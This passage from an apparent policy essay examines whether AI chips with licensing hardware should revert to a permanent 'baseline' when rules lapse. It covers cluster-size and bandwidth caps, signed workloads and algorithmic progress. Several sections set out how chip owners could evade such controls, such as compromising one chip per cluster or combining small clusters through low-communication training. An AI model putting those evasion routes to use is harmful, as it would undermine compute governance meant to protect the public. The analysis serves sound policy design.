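With a baseline, the data centre loses its largest job but very little of its computing capacity. It could divide the 12,000 training chips into 750 clusters of 16 and use them to serve more customers. A chatbot company that only runs small models might barely notice the failed talks, while a laboratory that trains large ones would have to stop its main work. On day 120, the laboratory would need to accept version 8 to resume training, but the chatbot company could refuse it indefinitely.

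A baseline would help with accidents too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different kind of licensing hardware, which has no baseline. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread throughout each chip. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance and every operation lowers it, and when it reaches zero the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

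Petrie suggests making each licence valid for several days in case a data centre loses its connection to the authority that issues them, and delivering new ones by satellite or on physical storage devices in an emergency. Losing every copy of the keys used to sign licences would be worse, because the chips would never run again, so he suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. If the chips had a baseline, either accident would stop only the larger jobs, although losing the keys would stop those permanently.

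### Jobs in progress and encrypted models

Aarne and Petrie write that an expired device locks down or reverts to a baseline, but they do not describe what would happen to the job it was running. The job could halt immediately or have a few minutes to save its work. For an ordinary training run, the difference would probably be small. Operators regularly save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, because hardware fails often. Meta's Llama 3 training stopped about once every three hours. The operator would also know the expiry date in advance, unlike the time of a hardware failure.

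To switch to the baseline, the chips would have to leave their large cluster and form smaller ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar control, in which a regulator caps how many other chips each chip may communicate with. The chips check this cap periodically and cut connections if the regulator has lowered it. With a baseline, the cap would drop to a fixed value when the rules expired, without anyone having to authorise the change.

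The regrouping would probably erase anything the operator had not saved. In Petrie and Aarne's method for counting operations, every chip in a new cluster first switches off and on again to erase stored data. A baseline that used the same method would erase whatever was left of the training run.

Forming the new clusters could also leave the owner dependent on an outside authority. Each guarantee processor needs its partners' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor could request them from a governance body that approves the cluster, or look them up in a table stored on the device. A baseline should use the table, because a body that had refused to renew the rules might also refuse to approve clusters. But the table would become outdated as the operator replaced broken chips. If new entries needed a signature from the same body, that body could slowly weaken the baseline by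 refusing to sign entries for replacement chips.

Returning to the baseline could also erase the record of how much compute a model has used. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a model has used 9 × 10^25 when the rules expire. The owner continues training it slowly on baseline chips, which keep no running total. If the owner later moved it back to a large cluster as a new model, the count would restart at zero. Building the full counting system into the baseline would solve this, but it would make the permanent code much larger. It would be simpler for chips with a current ruleset to treat everything from a baseline chip as outside data, subject to the usual audit or delay.

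Encrypted models are harder to handle because a device needs its private keys to read them. A flexHEG would wipe its keys after tampering, but wiping them after a missed renewal would be far too drastic, because the owner might permanently lose access to models stored only in encrypted form, even if the approvers signed a new ruleset the next day. If the device kept its keys, a model on a locked chip would only be unavailable until the next update.

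A chip that returns to its baseline still runs, so its designers have to decide what it may do with a model shared under the expired rules. Petrie and colleagues imagine a leading AI developer giving another state irrevocable access to its model on flexHEG chips. The recipient could run the model but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. If the chips locked down when their rules expired, the recipient would lose that access. A baseline could preserve it, but would have to keep enforcing the developer's conditions. Otherwise the recipient could let the rules lapse and remove the safeguards, and few developers would share a model on those terms.

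The simplest option is to keep such models encrypted until the chip has a valid ruleset again. This protects the developer, but a state that relied on a foreign model would lose it on day 91, just as it would under lockdown. So the chatbots in the example would keep running only if the data centre held their weights in a form the baseline could use. A state that wanted the baseline to protect it from foreign pressure would need suitable models of its own.

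### Code that owners cannot be forced to repair

The main technical difficulty is that the approvers must not be able to change the baseline without the owner's consent, because if they could force a repair onto the chip, they could also force a new baseline that permitted nothing. This restriction means that a mistake in the baseline can last for the life of the chip.

If the baseline mistakenly permits too much, an owner can always exploit the mistake by letting the chip's rules expire. Owners would gladly install a repair if the baseline wrongly refused jobs on 12 chips, so overly permissive mistakes are the ones likely to last.

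A mistake in the permanent code could affect more than small jobs, because that code would probably also check whether a ruleset had expired and select which one to load. An error in that part could let an owner run a forged ruleset, and the limits on large training runs would then fail too. A chip that locks down also needs permanent code, but it only has to recognise a valid update and refuse everything else. A chip with a baseline must also recognise permitted work, so more can go wrong.

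Designers could handle repairs in several ways, and each leaves someone exposed.

**No repairs.** The manufacturer could build the baseline into the circuits so nobody could change it. Petrie's off-switch stores its public keys this way to prevent anyone from misconfiguring them later, by accident or on purpose. A fixed baseline gives owners the strongest protection against the approvers, but owners could not install a repair even if they wanted one.

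To allow repairs, the chip could accept a new baseline, but only if both the approvers and the owner signed it. A government could order companies under its jurisdiction to sign, so this requirement would protect owners better against a foreign coalition than against their own state.

If forced repairs required every approver's signature, a state among the approvers could block any repair that would weaken its own baseline. The requirement would not protect smaller states without a signature, or private owners whose government sided with the other approvers.

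The chip could accept only forced repairs that leave certain promises unchanged, such as the right to use clusters of 16 chips. But it would then have to check whether a complicated new program kept the old promise, the same problem that made general rules about future rules so difficult.

Repairs with the owner's consent seem the most practical of these. They keep the promise to owners and can still correct honest mistakes on most chips. Chips also lose importance with age, which is another reason to accept some risk. If Petrie and Aarne are right that an older generation leaves frontier use within about four years of its replacement, a loophole on those chips would gradually matter less for training the largest models. It would still matter for small but dangerous jobs, which need fewer chips.

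### How small and reliable could the permanent code be?

Computer makers have long built devices with code that they cannot update. Often this is a short program, fixed in the chip, that runs when the device starts and checks the software that loads next. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in this code that affected iPhone models launched between 2011 and 2017. Apple could not fix the flaw with a software update because the code was part of the chip. Apple had great expertise and a strong interest in getting that code right, which suggests that careful engineering alone would not be enough for a baseline.

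Making the permanent part very small would help, because reviewers could examine all of it. Petrie estimates that one of his security blocks, which checks a licence and counts down an allowance, would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Even 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

A baseline has to do more than a security block, which works without information about what the chip is computing or how many other chips are involved. A baseline that allows 16-chip clusters must identify each chip's partners, keep the cluster from growing, and limit what passes between clusters. If it also allows approved models, it must recognise them, and if it handles encrypted models, it must protect them.

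A more capable security processor might have roughly as much memory as Caliptra, an open design for a component that secures data-centre chips. Caliptra's core has 256 KiB of memory for instructions and the same amount for data, according to CHIPS Alliance's *hardware spec*. Programs may not use all of this space, and Caliptra was not designed to judge AI workloads. A baseline that did little more than count partners might fit in a similar space, but nobody appears to have written one to test this.

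Mathematical proof could make the code more reliable than testing alone. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of its code met their specification. This is encouraging because a baseline might need a similar amount of code or less. Aarne and Petrie name seL4, OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising open projects, and think flexHEGs might use some of them directly.

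The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. That assumption would be less safe for a baseline, because the chip's owner might be a state that could tamper with it in its own laboratory, and physical interference can make a chip produce the wrong result even when its code is perfect. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences much harder to verify than software or a processor's logical design. A proof of the baseline's code would therefore depend on an enclosure that nobody could prove secure in the same way.

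Duplication can catch some of the remaining errors. Petrie proposes putting several differently designed security blocks in each chip so that no single flaw defeats them all. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and, if one result differs, using the result the other two share. Three teams could also write the baseline code independently. This would protect against a coding mistake by one team, but if the agreed specification omitted a limit on traffic between clusters, all three versions would have the same loophole.

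Cryptography can also become outdated. Petrie warns that quantum computers might one day forge the signatures that his blocks accept, and he suggests including some blocks that use other methods. A baseline that only limits cluster size is much safer to make permanent than a list of approved models that the approvers can extend by signing new ones. Forged approvals would be useless under a size limit, though the chips would still need a secure way to identify each other. With a list, an owner who had a stolen or broken key could approve any model, and the approvers could not cancel that key without the owner's help.

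## What computation could a baseline allow?

Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to decide what a baseline permits. It could let a chip run anything its owner likes, as long as the chip belongs to a small, isolated cluster. It could also let chips in larger clusters run specific programs that authorities have judged safe, such as a particular chatbot with its safeguards in place. A baseline could include both.

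### Any computation on a small cluster

A limit on cluster size has the practical advantage that a chip can enforce it without identifying the workload. The chip only has to count the other chips in its group and measure how much data leaves the group. A limit on total FLOP would need a trustworthy meter on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, places such meters at the research and development stage.

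Petrie and colleagues give two reasons for allowing small clusters. A cluster may be too weak to do anything highly dangerous, or so small that malicious actors could get the same computing power from chips outside the scheme. The second reason applies even if small computations are not always safe. Petrie and colleagues concede that some very small ones could be dangerous, but argue that restricting them is largely futile.

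Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and that a training run uses 40% of this. In a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, a cluster of 16 performs

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

One chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a year on about 7,900 chips, or nearly 500 years on a cluster of 16.

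Governments and researchers have set or proposed limits at very different levels. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists several of them. The strictest limits in the table below come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

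| Limit | FLOP | Chip-years | Time for one cluster of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: training needs approval | 10^22 | 0.8 | 18 days |
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025: developers report training on biological sequences | 10^23 | 8 | 6 months |
| MIRI draft: training is illegal | 10^24 | 79 | 5 years |
| EU AI Act: developers must run safety evaluations | 10^25 | 790 | 50 years |
| California's SB 53: developers must report incidents | 10^26 | 7,900 | 500 years |

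A single cluster of 16 chips is far too slow to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, required about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the cluster 20 years. But the cluster could train a protein model past the old American reporting threshold in six months, and a laboratory with eight chips could do so in a year. If the approvers were as worried about such models as the American government was in 2023, an allowance of 16 chips would be too high.

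The MIRI draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place outside a monitored facility. The example baseline has the same limit. But under the draft treaty, the owner of a small cluster would still have to obey the training thresholds and would need approval after 18 days of continuous training, while chips on a baseline would keep running. A state that adopted both would have to enforce the lower thresholds by other means, such as inspections or tips from employees.

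A permanent limit of 16 chips would also allow more computation whenever a manufacturer made a faster chip. The draft treaty avoids this by counting in H100-equivalents. A baseline could do the same if manufacturers built a separate limit into each new chip design. Chips four times as fast as an H100, for example, would be limited to clusters of four.

### How chips would keep a cluster small

The simplest method is to fix the groups of chips before they are sold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls this a "fixed set", an idea that Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced in 2024. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod. Each chip can exchange data quickly with the others in its pod but only slowly with anything else. It also checks for changes to its firmware and for unfamiliar partners, and stops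 working if it finds either.

To implement a baseline, each chip could store a list of 15 permanent partners and ignore it while a valid ruleset was in force. When the ruleset expired, only the links on the list would stay open at full speed. The owner would not have to set anything up or ask anyone for permission.

Fixed groups are awkward because each chip that failed would permanently shrink its pod unless someone could authorise a replacement. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or about one for every five chip-years. At that rate a pod of 16 would have about three a year, though not every interruption means a chip has failed. The manufacturer could include spares, for example by putting 18 chips in each pod and letting any 16 of them work at once.

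Alternatively, owners could choose the groups, using the encrypted cluster formation that Petrie and Aarne designed. A governing body that approves clusters could also limit their bandwidth and duration, but a baseline would need limits that applied without anyone's approval.

It would also need to limit the right quantity. A cap on each chip's number of partners does not by itself cap the size of the cluster. In a common method of averaging results across a cluster, the chips pass data around a ring and each one talks to only two neighbours. Twelve thousand chips could work together this way even if none of them had more than 15 partners. The guarantee processors therefore have to confirm that all the members share one closed list. Petrie and Aarne do not write out a baseline version of their protocol, but it could work like this:

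1. The owner gives every device the same list of up to 16 device identities.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own identity on the list, counts the entries, and looks up the other members' public keys in its stored table.
3. The processors send each other signed hashes of the list. If any two hashes differ, they stop.
4. They erase whatever remains from earlier work, exchange session keys, and open fast links between the members.
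5. Each processor sends all other outgoing traffic through a slow channel and counts every byte. If the cluster may send *b* bits per second in total, each of the 16 chips gets *b*/16.

Some data centres use network switches that perform calculations on the data passing through them. Petrie and Aarne point out that such a switch would need its own guarantee processor, because it has to decrypt the data first. A baseline could exclude these switches, but the cluster would be slower.

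The guarantee processor also has to control every way out of the enclosure. Data can travel through the server's ordinary processor instead of the direct links between AI chips, which would be slower but might be fast enough for training. An owner also wouldn't have to break into every device, because one compromised chip in each cluster could secretly pass averaged results to the other clusters. If 12,000 chips formed 750 clusters of 16, compromising 750 chips would be enough.

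### Could many small clusters act as one?

A guarantee processor that works as intended can limit a cluster to 16 chips, but it cannot detect whether the cluster's owner has 749 others next to it. If 750 such clusters could combine their work without loss of efficiency, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. The bandwidth cap is meant to prevent this.

Until recently, slow links were a serious obstacle to large training runs. The chips in an ordinary run work on different examples and combine their corrections to the model after every step, so they need to exchange a lot of data quickly. Distributed low-communication training, or DiLoCo, reduces this need. Each group of chips separately trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then average their changes, and each continues from the result.

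According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), methods of this kind have reduced communication up to 500-fold for models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights). The results matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of the model. But researchers have mostly measured how well the models predict text during training, and know less about how well the models perform practical tasks after further tuning.

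Other work has gone well beyond 10 billion parameters. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, report pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 gigabit per second network. They found almost no loss of quality, and training ran 357 times faster than a standard method on the same network. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reviews evidence that DiLoCo-style methods still work when unreliable connections cause some groups to miss a round of averaging, and that these methods become more effective as models grow. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all the groups synchronise together. This keeps the chips busy more of the time, although the copies of the model can drift apart and make training less stable.

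Rahman simulated training one model across several clusters, each within MIRI's size limit, and concluded that a developer using ordinary internet connections could violate the draft treaty's ban on large training runs within two years, though efficiency falls as the number of clusters grows. The simulation extrapolates beyond the scale of published experiments, but it suggests that a limit on cluster size is not enough without other measures. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Memory matters because each cluster normally has to hold a full copy of the model.

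Rahman's clusters could use their whole internet connection, but a baseline could cap bandwidth at much less. If each cluster must send an update of *s* bits and the cap is *b* bits per second, the clusters can average their updates at most once every *s*/*b* seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, an uncompressed update to a model the size of Qi and colleagues' is about 1.7 × 10^12 bits and takes 29 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second.

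The cap could instead allow only what a text service needs. A cluster that writes 10,000 words a second, at about six bytes per word, sends roughly half a megabit per second. At that rate, the same update would take 41 days, and by then the copies would have drifted far apart. Compression, which DiLoCoX already uses, would shorten this time in proportion. Whoever sets the cap would have to leave a wide margin for better compression, since nobody could tighten it later without the owners' consent.

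A cap this low would work for a chatbot but rule out many other services. A company sending high-definition video to 200 viewers needs about 1 gigabit per second, the same bandwidth as the network on which Qi and colleagues trained their model. The guarantee processor could not raise the cap just for video, because an owner who may run any program could disguise a training update as video. A small-cluster baseline therefore cannot both prevent clusters from training together and allow everything that a small cluster can usefully do.

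Even a text-sized cap would hinder honest research. A laboratory would need about 19 days to export the finished weights of a 50-billion-parameter model, and it would also want to save checkpoints during training. One solution would be to let the cluster write to outside storage at full speed if it encrypted the data so that only its own members could read it. Other clusters could not use these files, so the files would not need to count towards the cap.

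Petrie and colleagues mention only a limit on outgoing bandwidth, which makes sense because owners have to load models that are hundreds of gigabytes. If the same limit, set for text output, applied to incoming data, loading a model with 107 billion parameters would also take 41 days.

Petrie and Aarne propose a different limit, which is to delay the data entering a cluster. They suggest that even a few seconds might meaningfully slow attempts to combine parallel jobs. That now looks optimistic, because the nanochat paper describes DiLoCo as tolerating several seconds of delay at each synchronisation, and Rahman found that delay on internet connections made no significant difference. A delay of hours would seriously hinder training, but it would also make chatbots unusable.

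No bandwidth cap would stop an owner from training a separate model on each cluster and combining the models afterwards. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that combining or further tuning exported models would help an owner more than having ten times the computing power. If they are right, designers could allow for this by setting the cluster size limit at about a tenth of the size they consider dangerous. A limit of 16 chips would then be appropriate only if clusters of 160 were still fairly safe.

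### Workloads with a permanent signature

Some harmless jobs do not fit on 16 chips. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about a trillion parameters at one byte each, plus some working space. A larger model would not fit, nor would a weather simulation designed for 2,000 chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign specific workloads as safe, which would let even chips on the baseline run them on clusters too large for unsigned workloads.

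For a chatbot, a signature on the model alone would not be enough. The approvers would have to sign at least four things.

| Part of the workload | What the approvers sign | What an owner could do if they left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the exact model | Load a different model into the approved program |
| Code | A hash of the program that runs the model | Load the approved model into a training program and change it |
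| Safeguards | The filters around the model, and a rule that the model never runs without them | Remove the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons |
| Configuration | The permitted cluster size and types of output | Export the model's internal calculations, which would make it easier to copy |

Making sure that the AI chip runs the signed program and nothing else is harder than comparing a file with a signed hash. Petrie and Aarne describe a method called static declaration, in which the owner gives the guarantee processor a complete description of the calculations in advance and the processor compares it with what the chip does. This suits a model that performs the same sequence of calculations for every input, but not a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's V3, which sends each piece of its input to only some of its parts, so that the calculations depend on the data. For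 mixture-of-experts models, the guarantee processor would have to record and check the operations as they happened, and the baseline's permanent code would have to include everything needed to do so.

The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to be about as fast as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could repeat roughly one calculation in 192. If the checks were independent, an owner who replaced 1,000 calculations with others would have a (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%, chance of escaping detection. Replacing two or three would usually go undetected but would achieve very little.

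Approvers would have to sign a workload again whenever it changed, because its hash would change too. A developer would need a new signature after correcting a mistake in the program or adapting it to a new chip, and so would a hospital after tuning an approved model on its own records. If the baseline also allowed small clusters, the hospital could run its version without a signature as long as the model fitted on 16 chips.

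A weather simulation that accepts only weather data is fairly safe to sign. But many scientific programs let users supply their own formulas or scripts, and a program that multiplies whatever matrices it receives can also train a neural network. The approvers would have to sign a narrower version of such a program, or limit the size of the cluster that may run the full version.

### Who could approve a workload

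Petrie and colleagues warn that states might undermine the international rules if they could approve their own workloads. Suppose a state signs a program that it describes as a chatbot but that also contains training code, and allows it to run on 16,000 chips. Those chips could train a frontier model whenever their ruleset lapsed. If the baseline were a guaranteed minimum, they could do so even under a strict ruleset. The other states could not withdraw the approval.

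Even an honest state could cause problems if it believed that its model needed fewer safeguards than its rivals would like. If it approved the model and later regretted doing so, the signature would remain valid on every chip that recognised it.

Requiring every approver's signature would prevent this, but any rival could then keep a state's own models off the baseline. A state that wanted to avoid depending on foreign models would need foreign permission to run its own. The approvers would at least not need to see the weights, because they could sign a hash of them together with a test score from a flexHEG device.

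The states could also divide the power by jointly writing and signing one standard program for running models, and letting each state choose the weights to run in it. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar approach in which developers can use the hardware only through a limited set of functions. If the standard program had no function for changing weights, a state could not use its approval to train anything. It could still run a dangerous model it had trained elsewhere, so the group would keep control over training on these chips but give up most of its control over deployment.

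### Ordinary service without a licence

Petrie and colleagues imagine most inference chips working without a licence, which would require authorities to sign most popular models and other common workloads. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version that separates research chips from deployment chips. Deployment chips would stay on a baseline that permits ordinary services but no research. Research chips would need updates, and any approver could halt frontier research by blocking them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might be a reasonable power to give each major state, because such research could affect everyone.

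Owners would lose a lot of flexibility if the separation between training and deployment chips were permanent. A company may want to move chips from serving customers to training when demand is low. It could do this by applying for a licence if the chips differed only in their licences. If the manufacturer had built the restriction into the deployment chips, the company could not use them for training and would have to buy enough of each type to cover its busiest periods.

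Permanently separating deployment chips from research chips would make the rules harder to evade. If all chips could accept a research licence, anyone who stole the issuers' keys could turn a huge stock of inference chips into training clusters. Stolen keys would be useless on chips built only for deployment, though the thief could still look for a flaw in the baseline.

### Can a chip tell inference from research?

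If only development needs a licence, the chip must be able to recognise it. Inspectors and monitoring software would look for signs such as how many chips work together, whether they run steadily at full speed, and how they exchange data. These signs fit the pre-training of a large model fairly well. But Petrie and Aarne warn that an automatic classifier would sometimes block legitimate work, and that an owner could keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it. A classifier in a permanent baseline would be especially vulnerable, because owners could spend years testing ways around it while it stayed the same.

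Signed workloads avoid this guesswork. If the signed program cannot change the model's weights, no training takes place on that chip while it runs the program. But much AI research consists of running models. Developers use models to write synthetic data for training other models. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task through inference, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

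A baseline that permitted only signed workloads would block part of this. Each adjustment gives the model new weights with a different hash, so baseline chips would not run it. The developer would need licensed chips for the attempts as well as the adjustments.

A small-cluster baseline would not block training in which a model makes many attempts and is then adjusted based on the results, because the clusters may run any model, including one still in training. Each cluster could load the latest weights, make thousands of attempts, and send the text to a single cluster that adjusts the model. The text would fit under even a tight outgoing cap, and the clusters would not need to exchange model updates. How much this matters depends on what share of the computing goes into the attempts, which varies with the training method.

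Limiting how much data a cluster may load would help a baseline allow chatbots while preventing reinforcement learning. An allowance of one terabyte a month would let an owner load a 200-gigabyte model five times, which is plenty for a chatbot but far too few for reinforcement learning, where the weights change constantly. The limit would hinder scientists who need to analyse large data sets on small clusters.

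Synthetic data is harder to control because an approved model can produce it without any change to its weights. The chip performs the same calculation whether a customer will read the model's answer or a developer will train on it. Training use can be caught only when the data enters a licensed training cluster, where an auditor could look for machine-written text. The alternative safeguard, a delay of several months, would achieve little because a good collection of solved mathematics problems would be nearly as useful three months later.

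The computation used to produce such data is also easy to understate. If a model makes 100 attempts at each problem and the developer keeps one, the other 99 also used computing power. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that even the full system for counting operations could miss some of that work because it counts only computation that could have influenced the data a device sends on.

A model may also do AI research itself, by designing experiments and writing code for the next model. Scher and colleagues accept that if an existing AI system could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. Under a baseline, the approvers could refuse to sign any model that was good at AI research, or sign it only with a safeguard that rejected requests for such research. But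 the safeguard would have to allow ordinary programming, and an engineer speeding up a company's database may ask for much the same help as one speeding up a training run.

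## Would permissions fixed today stay safe as AI improves?

A baseline that allows any computation on 16 chips would still allow it ten years later, when researchers will probably know how to do far more with 16 chips. The approvers would judge the permission once, by what AI could do at the time, and could not withdraw it later without the owners' consent. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger in any rule that can only become looser, because better methods could make computations dangerous even below a cautious limit.

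In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects regulators to lower their training limits and monitor smaller clusters as methods improve. He thinks governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Until then, regulators can keep lowering the limits under his approach. With a baseline, they could not lower the limit on chips already sold.

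### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress usually means the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, through both better methods and better data. In 2024 Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, published what became the standard estimate. They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This is a gain of slightly less than threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not the later training that has since become important.

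Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. But the result depends heavily on *k*, which they could estimate for only three families of Llama models. Two of these imply a gain of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 to 50.

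MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each score on a combined benchmark index, the author took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the author averaged the lines. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In the paper's online discussion, a critic pointed out that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

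A lower figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports experiments showing that the advantage of newer model designs over old ones grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, these results work out to 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, about half of what a 16-chip cluster performs in a year. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's newsletter reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

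### What a fixed limit could be worth in five years

A cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training in a year. If algorithmic progress makes each operation *g* times as useful every year, after *t* years the same cluster can match a run of 2 × 10^23 × *g*^*t* FLOP at today's efficiency. The table applies this formula to several of the estimates of *g*.

| Gain per year | Basis | One year's training, five years from now, in today's FLOP | Years until one year's training matches 10^26 of today's FLOP |
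|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | Epoch AI, from experiments on model design | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 |
| 3× | Roughly the 2024 estimate | 5 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.5 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 × 10^28 | 2.7 |
| 20× | MIRI, overall expectation | 6.4 × 10^29 | 2.1 |

Even at the lowest rate, the small cluster would pass the level at which the EU requires safety evaluations today. At threefold a year, it would reach half of California's 10^26 threshold, and at sixfold it would reach 16 times that threshold.

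The larger numbers are not believable as forecasts. Some of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. Distillation helps a small cluster catch up with an existing model, but it cannot produce a model better than the best teacher available. A figure such as 6.4 × 10^29 FLOP describes a model that nobody has yet trained, so a small cluster would have no teacher that capable to learn from.

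The size of the run matters too. Ho and colleagues assumed that progress helps small and large runs equally, because they had too little data to test this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past improvements have mainly helped large runs, and that in an extreme case capabilities would stop improving if compute stopped growing. But it also suggests that researchers who could not get more compute might develop better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do. A strict ruleset with a permissive baseline would give many researchers a reason to do this.

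Evidence suggests that the gains can be large for smaller models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A cluster of 16 chips would have needed over seven months for the larger training run and less than five days for the smaller one. When small developers were included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold, though some of their models may owe their scores to specialised tuning.

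None of these estimates measures danger directly. A model could match a larger one on multiple-choice questions and still be much worse at planning a cyberattack. But the approvers would have to choose a permanent limit without knowing whether small-scale training will improve by a factor of 50 or several thousand within a chip's working life.

### Models that already fit on a small cluster

An owner can load a dangerous model that somebody else has trained. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few.

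Many developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Barnett says the weights of the leading ones take up about 1 terabyte, citing the Kimi team among others. A model of that size fits in the memory of 16 H100s, or of fewer chips if each has more memory.

These models are not far behind the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the lag at three months. The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune models to public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate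 the gap by almost a factor of two, although hosting services may have run the open models badly in some of the private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

So a baseline that allows any program on 16 chips already allows most of what the best models could do four to eight months ago. This is a more immediate problem than training, because 16 chips would need several years of progress to match a frontier training run. The problem could become less serious if developers stopped publishing their strongest models or if those models outgrew 16 chips, but neither change would remove the models already published. Barnett says that verifying that every copy of a model is gone is an unsolved problem.

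Running models is also becoming more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, excluding cheaper hardware and similar effects, this efficiency has improved at close to the same rate as pre-training efficiency. If that continues, the same 16 chips could do nearly three times as much work of a given quality each year as the year before. Developers can also use ten to a hundred times more compute in training to make a model that needs about a tenth as much compute to run. They could therefore use large licensed clusters to produce models designed to work well on small unlicensed ones.

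The operator with 12,000 chips in the earlier example could run at least 750 copies of a 1-terabyte model, one on each cluster. Some models also give better results when they work on a problem for longer. Barnett suggests that a dangerous result requiring a very large amount of such computation might be feasible only on large clusters that authorities already monitor. This would be true of a single computation that needs fast links between thousands of chips, but the operator could still search 750 programs for security flaws, because each cluster can search one program without communicating with the others.

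### Models approved too early

A baseline could instead permit only models that the approvers have signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues warn that irrevocable approval is risky because people may not discover a model's full danger until long after its release. They give no examples, but there is good evidence that a model's abilities can grow after its weights are final. In 2022, for instance, researchers found that existing language models solved many more arithmetic problems when prompted to reason step by step. A signature on the weights and code would not prevent such an improvement, because the prompt is part of the user's input.

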